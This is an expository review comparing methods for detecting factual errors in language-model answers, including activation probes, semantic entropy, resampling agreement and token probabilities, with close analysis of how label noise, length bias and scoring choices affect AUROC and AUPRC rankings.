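Using even a good probe to stop errors can also block many correct answers. Obeso and colleagues tested this on the short questions of SimpleQA by halting Llama 70B whenever the probe's score for a token passed 0.5. This cut incorrect answers from about 549 to about 95 per 1,000 questions, but it also cut correct answers from about 212 to about 96.

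### How strong was the rival semantic entropy?

Semantic entropy was designed for questions, so Obeso and colleagues had to adapt it to an entity in the middle of a paragraph. They cut the answer off just before the entity and had the model continue from there ten times, each time for up to twice the entity's length. GPT-4.1 then grouped the continuations by meaning, and the entity's score was the entropy over those groups.

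One weakness of this version is that it loses the evidence from omissions. If Velling's biography is cut off after "won a national science prize in", the continuations can disagree about the year but can't leave out the invented prize. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, a claim's omission from fresh answers was useful evidence that it was false.

The other weakness is that continuations can differ without conflicting. After "She studied", one continuation might be "in Copenhagen" and another "botany". These count as disagreement even though both could be true. Token probabilities have the same kind of noise, which may explain why this version of semantic entropy did about as well as perplexity or slightly worse.

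*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts semantic entropy differently, using 25 complete fresh answers and grouping them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. These answers can omit the prize, but if all 25 do, they form a single group and the entropy is 0, the same as if all 25 had supported the claim. The fraction of supporting answers would be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

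Obeso and colleagues' results are strong evidence that probes beat token probabilities on entities, but weak evidence that they beat agreement between repeated answers. Plain and network-based agreement scored 0.72 to 0.90 on biographies in other studies, overlapping the probes' 0.82 to 0.93 on LongFact and LongFact++. Counting how many newly generated full answers support each of Obeso and colleagues' entities would allow a direct comparison.

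### An earlier comparison of five methods

*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) compared a trained probe with token probability, stated confidence, agreement and a version of P(True). It tested eight open models from the Falcon and Mistral families on much simpler material than long answers. One test used single statements such as "Victor Hugo was born in France", with false versions that named a different country. The other used short questions from PopQA, and each method had to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly.

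The probe, a three-layer network, did best in both tests. On the statements, its AUPRC was on average about 0.3 higher than token probability's. Stated confidence on one instruction-tuned Mistral model came close, but every other combination of method and model was at least 0.1 behind. On PopQA, most of the other methods were close to guessing or worse.

But the other signals were at a disadvantage for reasons that have little to do with long answers. The models hadn't written the statements, so a low token probability might reflect only unusual wording. On PopQA, token probability measured how likely the question's words were, not the answer's. Gabriel and Wang later showed that the answer's first token works well as a signal on PopQA questions. Agreement was tested only on PopQA, because there is nothing to resample when a statement is already complete.

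### Probes for whole claims

An entity probe can miss a claim that wrongly connects two real entities, such as a scientist and a prize that someone else won. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on claims instead. Their "uncertainty head" is a small transformer (the type of network that language models use) with about 10 million parameters. It reads the language model's attention weights to the few preceding tokens and the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, then averages its results over the tokens that express a claim. It adds about 5% to the time needed to write an answer.

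They trained the head on biographies written by Mistral 7B, with labels from GPT-4o, and tested it on biographies and seven other topics. The table shows AUPRC for false claims. CCP is Fadeeva and colleagues' method for removing uncertainty about wording from token probabilities, and SAPLMA is an older probe that reads hidden activations.

| Subject | Guessing | CCP | SAPLMA | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
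| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

The head beats CCP on every subject, usually by more than 0.1. One of the researchers invented CCP, so the team probably implemented it well. They didn't test agreement or stated confidence.

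These results support trained classifiers, but not hidden activations in particular. When Shelmanov and colleagues gave the same network only hidden activations, its AUPRC on a validation set of biographies was 0.58. With attention weights and token probabilities instead, it was 0.64, and adding hidden activations lowered it to 0.59. They argue that activations contain a lot of information about the subject matter, which the network memorizes instead of learning general signs of error. Networks using activations began to overfit after one to three passes through the data, while those using attention could go ten without overfitting.

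The amount of training data may matter here. Shelmanov and colleagues' largest training set came from 3,300 prompts, while Obeso and colleagues trained their main probes on about 25,000 responses. SAPLMA also averages its token scores over the claim, which can hide a single informative token. These two studies don't show whether activations or attention would do better with the same data and the same way of combining tokens.

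More complex probes might also extract more from the same activations. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) reported an AUROC of 0.90 for a linear probe and 0.95 for a multilayer one on Qwen2.5-7B's LongFact answers. These numbers are suspect because the AUROC equals the accuracy to four digits in every row of their results, which is very unlikely by chance. If the figures are really accuracies, they are weak evidence that the probes detect false claims, because most tokens in an answer aren't false and a probe that flags nothing would still be highly accurate.

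Their perplexity baseline is also odd, scoring 0.46 on LongFact and 0.30 on TriviaQA. Both scores are worse than guessing, while Obeso and colleagues' perplexity scores on these two sets ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 for the Llamas. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the share of false tokens caught on LongFact rose only from 0.69 to 0.70. There is little reason yet to prefer the multilayer probe.

### Labels that the other signals don't get

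The main objection to these comparisons is that probes are trained on thousands of labelled examples, while perplexity, agreement and ordinary stated confidence use none. Mahaut and colleagues concede that training gives their probe a clear advantage. A probe can learn both what the model is unsure of and what its graders count as false. On this view, a fair test would give every signal the same training data.

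For self-evaluation, Obeso and colleagues trained the models on up to 10,000 labelled sentences to say whether a sentence contained a hallucination. The scores barely improved, which suggests that labels alone don't explain the probes' lead. But this may not have been the best way to train stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues' method, which rewards accurate confidence, improved it far more. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that other designs, such as letting the model reason before it judges a sentence, might work better.

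The closest evidence for token probabilities is Liu and Wang's test of LitCab, which uses labelled data to adjust those probabilities. The adjustment raised the AUROC by only about 0.03 at most. This too suggests that training on labels doesn't fully explain the probes' advantage, although LitCab was trained and tested on different data from Obeso and colleagues' probes.

Agreement is harder to compare fairly because it produces one number per claim, and recalibrating that number doesn't change the ranking. Labels could improve the ranking only if the classifier also received other information, such as the claim's length or its place in the network of answers.

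The objection can also be tested by training probes without truth labels. The probes in *Semantic Entropy Probes* learn to predict semantic entropy instead. Obeso and colleagues report that these probes detect errors somewhat less well than semantic entropy computed from samples. So activations are informative without truth labels, but a probe probably needs those labels to beat the sampling method it imitates.

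The objection matters less to someone choosing a signal, because labels are worth using if they are available. Labels made for one model's answers can also be reused for another model. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B performed about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers as when trained on Mistral's own, with a difference of at most 0.02. Obeso and colleagues have released their labelled answers, so new users may not have to pay for labelling. It is harder to say whether a probe still works on material unlike its training data.

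### From long answers to short ones, and to other models

Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers transfer to short ones much better than the reverse. On TriviaQA, linear probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 of probes trained on short ones. But on LongFact, probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind those trained on long ones, however many examples they had. This is unfortunate because short answers are much easier to label.

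This may be because long answers contain more varied examples. A trivia answer has one fact in a predictable place, while a paragraph contains dates, names and citations in many contexts. The researchers also kept only trivia questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five, so a probe trained on them gets no examples of questions the model answers correctly only some of the time.

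The main probes also transferred to mathematics. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the linear probe on Llama 70B scored 0.86, compared with 0.79 for the best rival, although its training labels covered only entities. On Llama 8B, the linear probe only about matched semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, the linear probe on Llama 8B scored 0.92, behind plain entropy at 0.94, even though it had trained on some TriviaQA questions. Linear probes therefore don't always win outside long answers, but the versions with adapters came first in all four cases.

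The probes performed as well on HealthBench's medical prompts as on LongFact. But this is only a mild test of unfamiliar subject matter, because LongFact++ includes medical topics. The same method also labelled both datasets. Even where a probe still ranks claims well, the right threshold may differ between subjects.

Probes can also score text that another model wrote. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe with adapters on each of their five models and used it to score the other four models' answers. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on answers from the probe's own model. Token probabilities seem far less robust to this swap, judging by the poor results Yeh and colleagues got when they used other models to score biographies written by ChatGPT.

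This result partly undermines the original argument for probes. If a probe on a different model does nearly as well, most of what it uses can't be private information about how the original model produced the claim. The probe may instead be measuring how plausible the text is to the model reading it. Probes on larger models did better, which fits this explanation if larger models know more, but those models also had larger adapters. Training an ordinary text classifier with little factual knowledge on the same labels would help test whether knowledge matters. If the classifier performed well, the probes would probably be relying on style.

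Other research finds similar transfer between models on simpler tasks. *FacLens* (2025) describes a probe that uses a model's activations on a question to predict whether the model will answer it incorrectly. Different models' activations show similar patterns, so a probe trained on one model can be used on another.

### Where transfer fails

Some probes have performed much worse on new data. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, studied RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied text. The tasks are question answering, summarization and turning structured data into prose. A linear probe on Llama-2-7B had an AUROC of 0.80 over the whole collection, but only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task.

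The gap exists because the tasks have very different error rates. Human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of Llama-2-7B's data-to-prose answers but in only about half of its answers on the other tasks. Flagging every data-to-prose answer gives an AUROC of 0.71, about the same as two published detectors. A probe can easily do this because the task can be identified perfectly from the activations.

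When Dubanowska and colleagues applied the RAGTruth probe to SQuAD, a set of questions about passages of text, its AUROC fell to 0.51. More complex detectors did little better. Dubanowska and colleagues also cite earlier work in which SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance when the test sentences contained negations.

These failures don't show that Obeso and colleagues' probes would fail in the same way. The detectors in this study judged whole answers instead of single entities, and an error meant a conflict with the supplied text rather than with real-world facts. Still, the study shows why a high score on mixed data isn't enough.

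More recent results are mixed. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on RAGTruth and tested them on a different dataset, HaluEval. The probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, although the training data included summaries. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) concludes that detectors trained on one domain don't generalize to others. In *HACK* (2025), however, probes lost less than 5% when the researchers changed the kind of prompt that led the model into error. Changing the prompt seems to matter less than changing the subject or the task.

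Mahaut and colleagues' probes fell between these extremes when trained on the simple statements and tested on statements made from PopQA questions and answers. Their AUPRC dropped by 0.15 to 0.31, leaving it between 0.59 and 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Shelmanov and colleagues also found a partial failure, on claims from long answers. SAPLMA, trained on English biographies, scored below CCP on inventions and on Chinese biographies (0.33 against 0.44 for Gemma 2 9B). The uncertainty head beat CCP in both cases, which again suggests that attention weights transfer better than hidden activations.

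Broader training data can help a lot. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B with several kinds of true and false statements, including deliberate lies. A probe trained on one kind of lie scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. But a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. The activations therefore contain a pattern that separates true from false statements across these kinds, though a probe trained on narrow data may learn a different one. Adding other subjects to the biographies used to train Shelmanov and colleagues' head raised its AUPRC by at most 0.02, perhaps because the head already transferred fairly well.

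### Truth or recall?

Varied training data may not fix every failure. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the result is true. In their example, a model that has often seen Barack Obama mentioned with Chicago can produce the true statement that he studied there or the false one that he was born there, through much the same internal process.

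To test this, Cheang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B complete 12,293 short factual statements. They then blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. They classed a wrong answer as an error based on a learned association if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, and as unassociated otherwise.

The detectors separated unassociated errors from correct answers well, with AUROC scores of 0.86 to 0.93, but scored only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors based on associations. Similarly, a model trained to decline to answer refused in 82% of the unassociated cases but only 33% of those based on associations.

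Only 16% of Llama's errors in this test came from learned associations, so a probe could miss most of those errors and still get a high overall AUROC. The results come from single short answers, and the boundary between the two kinds of error depends on the researchers' threshold. Applying the same test to the false entities in Obeso and colleagues' long answers would show how many of the errors their probes miss come from learned associations.

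## Whether errors in the truth labels decide the ranking

A comparison counts a signal as right when it matches the truth label, even when the grader labelled the claim wrongly. If these errors favour one kind of signal, some or all of its lead could come from them. Errors unrelated to any signal make all the signals look worse but don't change their order, while errors correlated with a signal can move it up or down the ranking.

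### Random errors

Suppose that a share a of the claims labelled true are really false, and a share b of those labelled false are really true. AUROC draws one claim from each group and asks whether the claim labelled true has the higher signal value. With a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and a signal whose AUROC would be 0.90 with perfect labels, four things can happen:

| The pair drawn | Share of pairs | Chance that the signal agrees with the labels |
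|---|---|---|
| Both labels right | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Both claims really true | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Both claims really false | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Both labels wrong | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.10 |

Multiplying across each row and adding up gives 0.78. With A for the AUROC under perfect labels, the sum is

(1 − a)(1 − b)·A + [(1 − a)b + a(1 − b)]·0.5 + ab·(1 − A)

and it simplifies to

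observed AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5)

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) derive the same four-part sum in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, but it holds only if the grader's errors are independent of the signal. Among claims that are really true, for example, the grader must be as likely to mislabel those with high signal values as those with low ones.

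The factor (1 − a − b) is the same for every signal, so random errors don't change the order as long as a and b add up to less than 1. They do shrink the gaps between signals by that factor, so two signals at 0.90 and 0.80 would appear at 0.78 and 0.71. They can't create a false lead except by chance in a small test.

Amit and colleagues, who built their benchmark to avoid label errors, confirmed this shrinkage in simulations. With 10% of labels wrong at random, a perfect signal's AUROC falls to 0.90, while that of a signal near 0.5 hardly changes. They also calculated that if half the claims are true, badly placed errors can shift the AUROC by up to twice the error rate, however good or bad the signal is. For a signal at 0.70, 10% random errors lower the AUROC by 0.04, but 10% badly placed errors could lower it by up to 0.20.

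### When the grader and the signal both respond to length

Santilli and colleagues showed that label errors related to a signal can change the ranking in practice. They tested eight signals on four sets of short-answer questions, using four models of about 7 billion parameters each that answered in one brief sentence. They then changed only the grader, comparing seven ways to decide whether an answer matched the reference. Some measured shared words, some compared numerical representations of the two texts, and some used a language model as a judge.

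ROUGE-L F1, a popular grader, combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference in the same order with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Suppose the question is where Marta Velling studied, and the reference answer is "Aarhus". The answer "Aarhus" scores 1. The answer "She studied at the university in Aarhus" is just as correct, but only one of its seven words matches, so it scores 0.25. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the grader marks it wrong.

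The product of token probabilities penalizes long answers too. The table shows four invented answers to different questions, with one token per word:

| Answer | In fact | ROUGE-L label | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | right | right | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Seven words | right | wrong | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| One word | wrong | wrong | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Seven words | wrong | wrong | 0.41 | 0.88 |

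With correct labels, the geometric mean has an AUROC of 1 and the product 0.75, but with the ROUGE-L labels, the geometric mean falls to 0.83 and the product rises to 1. A single wrong label reverses the order, because the product gives a low score to a correct answer, and that low score raises its AUROC when the grader marks the answer wrong.

Similarly, in the real data, the order of the signals changed with the grader, and the product, perplexity and probes moved the most. Santilli and colleagues also used answer length on its own as a signal. It was competitive when the grader compared words or numerical representations, but came last when a language model did the grading.

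Four people judged each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B as a check on which graders to trust. The language-model judges agreed best with these people, and their verdicts didn't depend on answer length. Most of the other graders agreed poorly and were very sensitive to the cut-off. ROUGE-L recall was an exception. It measures only how much of the reference appears in the answer, so it ignores the answer's length, but a model could raise its score by listing several guesses.

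The main claim-level studies all use language models as graders, so this error probably doesn't explain their results. But Santilli and colleagues warn that anything that influences both the grader and the signal has the same effect. Their examples include rare words, writing style, and using the same model to grade answers and compute a signal.

### Taking length out of the signal

Another way to break the link is to correct the signal instead of the grader. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) do this in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*. They fit a straight line that predicts an output's uncertainty score u from its length L, then keep only the difference from that line:

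corrected u = u − (αL + β)

In the four-answer example, the uncertainty score is the negative logarithm of the product, and the line predicts a score of 0.23 for a one-word answer and 0.82 for a seven-word answer. Both correct answers fall below the line and both wrong ones fall above it, so the corrected score ranks both correct answers as less uncertain than both wrong ones.

Switching from the product of token probabilities to perplexity can replace one length bias with the opposite one. In tests on translation, summarization and mathematics, uncertainty measured by the product rose with length, but perplexity tended to fall, even though it is an average per token.

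Length can also be a real sign of error. Translation quality hardly depended on it, but longer solutions to mathematics problems were wrong more often. For such tasks the researchers fit a second line, which predicts quality from length, and add its trend back to the score. The table shows the average change in PRR, with a range for translation because they used three measures of quality:

| Signal | Translation | Summarization | Mathematics |
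|---|---|---|---|
| Product of probabilities | +0.09 to +0.18 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity | +0.02 to +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Mean token entropy | +0.03 to +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| Word overlap between resampled outputs | 0.00 to +0.01 | +0.03 | 0.00 |

The mathematics column would make sense if long answers there were more often false, so that the product's bias against them was correct and perplexity's length bias was wrong. Resampling gained little because it already depended least on length.

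These tests scored whole outputs, so the gains on individual claims are unknown. The correction might narrow agreement's lead over token probabilities but probably wouldn't eliminate it, because a PRR gain of 0.09 is very roughly an AUROC gain of 0.05, and the gap Fan and colleagues found on biographies was 0.18.

Claims also need the second version of the method, since their length may be a real sign of error too. That version learns the effect of length from labels, so if the grader marks too many long claims false, the correction puts the grader's bias back into the signal.

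### An audit of the labels behind agreement

Bouchard and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash both as a grader and as one of the five models tested, so they checked whether it favoured its own answers. For each of four models, they took 200 claims that Gemini had marked true and 200 that it had marked false, and had GPT-4o grade them again. The two graders agreed on 89% to 92% of the claims. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.78 to 0.84 for claims but only 0.63 to 0.70 for whole sentences. Agreement was no higher for Gemini-2.5-Flash's claims than for GPT-4o's.

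Half of each sample carried each label, so if GPT-4o's verdicts were all correct, kappa would equal 1 − a − b, the shrinkage factor in the formula. Random errors at this rate would shrink the measured gaps to about 80% of their real size. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, so Gemini's labels may be more accurate than this suggests.

The results for stated confidence also show little sign of self-preference. If Gemini-2.5-Flash made the same mistakes when grading claims as when rating its confidence in them, its stated confidence should look unusually good. But its AUROC was 0.65, which placed it in the middle of the five models.

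A bigger weakness of the audit is that both graders compared claims with the same Wikipedia article. If Velling really won a minor prize that the article omits, both will label the claim false. The model's fresh answers are also likely to omit the prize, so agreement will give the claim a low score, which will be counted as correct. As in the length example, agreement would look more accurate than it is, here because the fact is obscure. Regrading the "false" claims with a web search would show how often this happens.

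### An audit of the labels behind probes

Obeso and colleagues checked their labels in two ways. A person checked 50 entities by web search and agreed with Claude 4 Sonnet's labels on 84% of them. Because the sample was small, the real agreement rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The researchers also paraphrased Wikipedia passages, planted errors in them and ran the grader on 100 of the altered passages. It caught 729 of the 904 planted errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

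If half of all entities were really false, these rates would give a = 0.19 and b = 0.16. By the formula, even a perfect signal would then score only 0.82, and no other share of false entities raises this limit noticeably. But the probes scored 0.85 to 0.90 on LongFact, so either the labels on real answers are better than those on the planted errors, or the grader's mistakes correlate with the probes' scores.

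The second explanation is plausible because the same grader labelled both the training and test data. If the grader often can't confirm the page numbers in genuine references, it answers "insufficient information", which the researchers count as false. A probe trained on these labels can learn to flag page numbers that are hard to confirm, and the test will count those flags as right even when the page numbers are correct. Agreement and token probabilities aren't trained on labels, so they can't learn this pattern. The probe performs similarly across types of entity, but this rules out only the crudest patterns, such as flagging every date.

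Random mistakes in the training labels would do less harm than consistent ones. The probe learns consistent mistakes, but random ones average out with enough examples. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) cites a 2015 result that training for the best AUROC on randomly mislabelled data has the same ideal solution as training on clean data.

A direct test would keep the trained probe fixed and have independent people relabel the test answers. If the original label errors were random, better labels should raise the AUROC of both the probe and the other signals, and widen the probe's lead. If the probe had learned the grader's biases, its lead should shrink. Santilli and colleagues did part of this test on short answers. They trained probes on labels from two graders, one a language model and the other based on word overlap. Probes were among the signals whose relative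 performance changed most depending on which grader labeled the test answers.

### Do the published leads survive?

The largest gaps in these comparisons may be too big for plausible label errors to explain. This argument works fairly well for agreement. In Bouchard and colleagues' test on GPT-4o's biographies, agreement beat stated confidence by 0.11. If the label errors are random, the real lead is 0.11 / 0.84, or about 0.13.

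Label errors that favour agreement could account for part of its lead over stated confidence, but they would have to favour agreement very strongly to account for all of it. If GPT-4o's verdicts are correct, about 15% of the pairs that AUROC compares contain at least one wrong label. If the two signals were equally good on the remaining pairs, the whole gap of 0.11 would have to come from that 15%. Agreement would then have to match the labels in those pairs about 71 percentage points more often than stated confidence does, for example 85% of the time against 14%.

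Label errors could decide the ranking more easily if both graders made the same mistakes. If another fifth of the claims labelled false were true but missing from Wikipedia, about a third of the pairs would contain an error, and the required difference would fall to 33 points. That would still be a strong bias, but not an absurd one. Farquhar and colleagues' hand-labelled test is somewhat reassuring because resampling also beat self-assessment there, though it covered only 150 claims.

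Small leads are much less secure. On questions about science and geography, agreement's smallest lead over stated confidence was 0.04. If the error rate was similar there, a difference of about 26 points between the two signals on the mislabelled pairs would be enough to produce that lead. Leads of 0.01 or 0.02, such as those of closeness over a plain count, are too small to rely on without better labels.

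The probes' lead is large, but the reply is weaker for them because they could have learned the errors. Applying the error rates from the planted-error test to the results on Llama-3.3-70B's LongFact answers, with half of the entities false, gives:

| | Linear probe | Best untrained rival |
|---|---|---|
| Measured AUROC | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Real AUROC if the errors are random | above 1, so impossible | 0.83 |
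| Real AUROC if the signal predicts only the grader's verdict | 0.74 | 0.64 |

The last row assumes that the signal predicts the grader's label equally well whether the label is right or wrong. The truth then acts as a noisy copy of the label, so the signal's AUROC is lower against the truth than against the labels. In the worst case for probes, this assumption holds for the probe, while the grader's errors are random with respect to the rival signal. The rival would then have the higher AUROC, at 0.83 compared with 0.74 for the probe.

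If the errors are split evenly between the two labels, the probe keeps its lead even in this worst case as long as fewer than about 12% of the labels are wrong. The human check gives an estimate of 16%, but it is too small to rule out 8%.

Other results make it unlikely that the probes learned only the web-search grader's tendencies. Linear probes trained only on long answers did nearly as well on TriviaQA as probes trained on short ones, although TriviaQA's labels come from known answers rather than web searches. Probes that had learned only the grader's tendencies should have done much worse. On mathematics problems, which also have known answers, the linear probe clearly outperformed the other methods with the larger Llama model but not with the smaller one. The probes must therefore have learned something about correctness itself, but their real lead on long answers could be well below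 the measured 0.15.

Obeso and colleagues' altered Wikipedia passages could help answer this question, because the researchers know which entities they changed. Running the probes on these passages would show whether the probes flag the same unchanged entities that the grader wrongly flagged.

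## Whether scoring choices decide the ranking

Even with perfect truth labels, two research teams could rank the same signals differently. Each team has to choose which claims to compare with each other, which class to detect, how to treat claims with equal scores, and how much work to put into each signal.

### Comparing claims across answers

Most published AUROC scores for claims are pooled, meaning they compare true and false claims from all answers together. A signal can get a good pooled score without separating true from false claims within any single answer.

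Take 100 claims about well-known people, 90 of them true, and 100 claims about obscure people, 40 of them true. Suppose a crude signal gives every claim about a well-known person a 1 and every claim about an obscure person a 0. The 130 true claims and 70 false ones make 9,100 pairs:

| True claim is about | False claim is about | Pairs | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a well-known person | an obscure person | 90 × 60 = 5,400 | right order | 5,400 |
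| a well-known person | a well-known person | 90 × 10 = 900 | tie | 450 |
| an obscure person | an obscure person | 40 × 60 = 2,400 | tie | 1,200 |
| an obscure person | a well-known person | 40 × 10 = 400 | wrong order | 0 |

The credit adds up to 7,050, so the pooled AUROC is 7,050 / 9,100, or 0.77. Within each group every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50 and the signal doesn't help someone reading one biography decide which claims to doubt.

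Suppose a second signal does not use fame but ranks true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.70 in each group. If its scores for true claims have the same distribution in both groups, and so do its scores for false claims, its pooled AUROC is also 0.70. The crude signal then has a higher pooled AUROC than the second signal (0.77 versus 0.70) but a lower AUROC within answers (0.50 versus 0.70).

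Pooled AUROC depends almost entirely on comparisons between claims from different answers. In a test with 500 biographies of equal length, at most one true–false pair in 500 comes from the same biography. Pooled AUROC therefore suits a service that sends the most doubtful claims from all its answers to human checkers, but not a reader who wants to know which sentences of one answer to look up.

Amit and colleagues measured both on tasks whose answers can be checked exactly. Many models had a within-answer AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7 for single units, such as one element of a matrix. But these tasks test computation, and strict marking by position probably lowers the scores, so the range may not apply to biographies.

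There is little evidence on ranking within factual answers. *CLUE* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports both "macro" and "micro" AUROC for concepts extracted from GPT-3.5's answers to questions. Its signal, a form of resampling agreement, is based on how strongly five answers entail each concept. The signal's macro AUROC was 0.87 to 0.88 on three datasets, and its micro AUROC was 0.80 to 0.84.

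Wang and colleagues don't define "macro" and "micro." A macro average usually means computing a score for each question and then averaging the scores, while a micro average pools all the questions and computes one score. If they use the terms this way, the signal ranked concepts better within a question than across questions. But Amit and colleagues, who cite *CLUE* for the terms, use "macro" for pooled AUROC, which would reverse the conclusion.

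The labels in *CLUE* are also a poor substitute for fact-checking. *CLUE* counts a concept as hallucinated if the reference answer doesn't entail it, so true details missing from the reference count as errors. The same small language-inference model produces both the labels and the signal, so its mistakes can make the signal look better than it is.

Bouchard and colleagues provide indirect evidence from biographies. They compared each biography's average agreement score with its share of true claims and found a correlation between 0.56 and 0.73, depending on the model. Agreement therefore helps considerably in identifying unreliable biographies, which raises its pooled AUROC without helping anyone choose between claims in the same biography. GPT-4o had both the lowest correlation and the lowest pooled AUROC.

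Pooling may help other signals by a different amount. The geometric mean of a biography's token probabilities correlated with accuracy at 0.56 on GPT-4o-mini and 0.47 on GPT-4o, but only 0.03 on the two Gemini models. Bouchard and colleagues don't report this correlation for stated confidence, so it isn't clear how much of agreement's lead over stated confidence comes from pooling. Computing the AUROC separately for each biography from the existing scores and labels would answer this.

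### Details, lines and sentences

Amit and colleagues also found that pooled AUROC was significantly higher for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, than for single units, while calibration changed much less. One likely reason for the higher AUROC is that a line contains more tokens, so random variation in any one token's probability matters less. Their main measure of ranking is pooled AUROC for lines, the most favourable combination for the signals they tested.

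In factual text, larger units are harder to classify as true or false. For Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies, Bouchard and colleagues' entailment score had an AUROC of 0.79 on claims but 0.68 on sentences. The best sentence-level result was lower than the best claim-level result in all ten combinations of model and prompt set. A sentence contained about five claims on average, and a single false claim makes the whole sentence false, even if newly sampled answers support the other four.

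Scores for different units, such as Obeso and colleagues' entities and Bouchard and colleagues' claims, therefore shouldn't be compared directly.

### Finding true claims or finding false ones

AUPRC figures are even harder to compare because Jiang and colleagues detect false claims, while Bouchard and colleagues' figures make sense only for detecting true ones. On GPT-4o's biographies, for example, one version of re-asking has an AUROC of 0.60 but an AUPRC of 0.83. For detecting false claims, random guessing would have an AUPRC of 0.21, and such a weak signal could hardly reach 0.83.

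Jiang and colleagues don't report the share of false claims, but one of their weakest signals gives an estimate. In-line stated confidence for GPT-4 on long-form PopQA had an AUROC of 0.499, which is guessing, so its AUPRC of 0.325 should be close to the share of false claims. The table compares the two conventions:

| | GPT-4o, biographies (Bouchard and colleagues) | GPT-4, PopQA (Jiang and colleagues) |
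|---|---|---|
| Guessing level for true claims | 0.79 | about 0.67 |
| Guessing level for false claims | 0.21 | about 0.33 |
| Class detected | true | false |
| AUPRC of agreement, ten answers | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| AUROC of agreement, ten answers | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The ranking that scored 0.57 has a higher AUROC than the one that scored 0.90, although its score looks far worse. The 0.57 is also further above its own guessing level, by 0.25 compared with 0.11 for the 0.90.

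The same problem arises within one study when models differ in accuracy. In Bouchard and colleagues' test, agreement has a higher AUPRC on GPT-4o's biographies than on GPT-4o-mini's, 0.90 to 0.85, although its AUROC is lower, 0.72 to 0.77. The reason is that 79% of GPT-4o's claims are true, compared with 65% of GPT-4o-mini's. A simple correction is to compute the share of the possible gain over guessing:

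(AUPRC − guessing level) / (1 − guessing level)

This gives 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini, which matches the order by AUROC.

The two conventions still give different results after the correction. For the five claims about Marta Velling, the correction changes the AUPRC from 0.83 to 0.72 for false claims and from 0.92 to 0.79 for true ones, even though the scores and labels are identical. The results differ because AUPRC for true claims depends most on the top of the ranking, while AUPRC for false claims depends most on the bottom.

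This difference can change which signal ranks first. Plain agreement had the highest AUPRC in all ten of Bouchard and colleagues' combinations, but scores based on the claim network had the highest AUROC in seven. The gaps are tiny. When Jiang and colleagues scored the detection of false claims, closeness in the network beat plain agreement by a much wider margin, such as 0.86 to 0.76 on GPT-3.5's biographies.

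F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, can hide differences between signals. Bouchard and colleagues tested three signals on Llama 4's answers about science and geography, using the threshold with the best F1 for each. Agreement, closeness and re-asking had AUROC scores of 0.67, 0.66 and 0.58, but all three had an F1 of 0.84. Since 73% of the claims are true, accepting every claim would also give an F1 of about 2 × 0.73 / (1 + 0.73), or 0.84, so by this measure none of the signals is useful.

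### When many claims get the same score

With five answers, the number that support a claim can take only six values, from 0 to 5. In Jiang and colleagues' test, it could usually take only five, from 1 to 5, because each claim came from one of the answers they counted. Stated confidence often takes only a few values too.

AUROC gives half credit for such ties, which has the same expected result as breaking them at random, so a second signal that breaks them has to carry real information to raise the score. When Jiang and colleagues added stated confidence to agreement, the AUROC changed more favourably with five answers than with ten in all six combinations of model and prompt set. This would be expected if much of the benefit came from breaking ties.

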